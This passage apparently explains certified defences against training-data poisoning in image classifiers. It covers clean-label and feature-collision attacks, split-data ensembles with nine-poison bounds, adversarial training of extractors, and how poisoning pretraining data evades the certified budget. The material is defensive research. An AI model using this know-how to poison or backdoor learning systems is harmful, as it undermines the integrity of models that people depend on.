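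That second guarantee does not cover clean-label attacks, because the shared features were learned from the same training images, without their labels, so an altered image could change every head. If the developer instead froze an extractor trained on data the attacker could not tamper with, each head would depend only on its own part of the training set, and the proof would cover altered images too.

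The InceptionV3 test, in which a single feature-collision poison always sufficed, does not contradict the conjecture. The conjecture applies to the best possible learner, and the victim in that test trained a single head on all the data. If the developer had split the 1,800 clean images among 18 heads, and all 18 had classified a target correctly, the attacker would have needed at least nine poisons to change the result, however closely each one matched the target.

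Real extractors also allow collisions, in which an image of one class gets features close to those of another. The proof assumes a perfect extractor, which would put every dog photograph among the dogs, so correctly labelled additions could never mislead the learner. Peri and colleagues found that adversarial training of the extractor, which makes its features less sensitive to small pixel changes, stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks but reduced test accuracy from 94% to 85%.

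All of these guarantees treat the feature extractor as fixed and count only changes to the labelled training set. An attacker who poisons the pretraining data can therefore influence every head or neighbour at once without using any of the certified budget.
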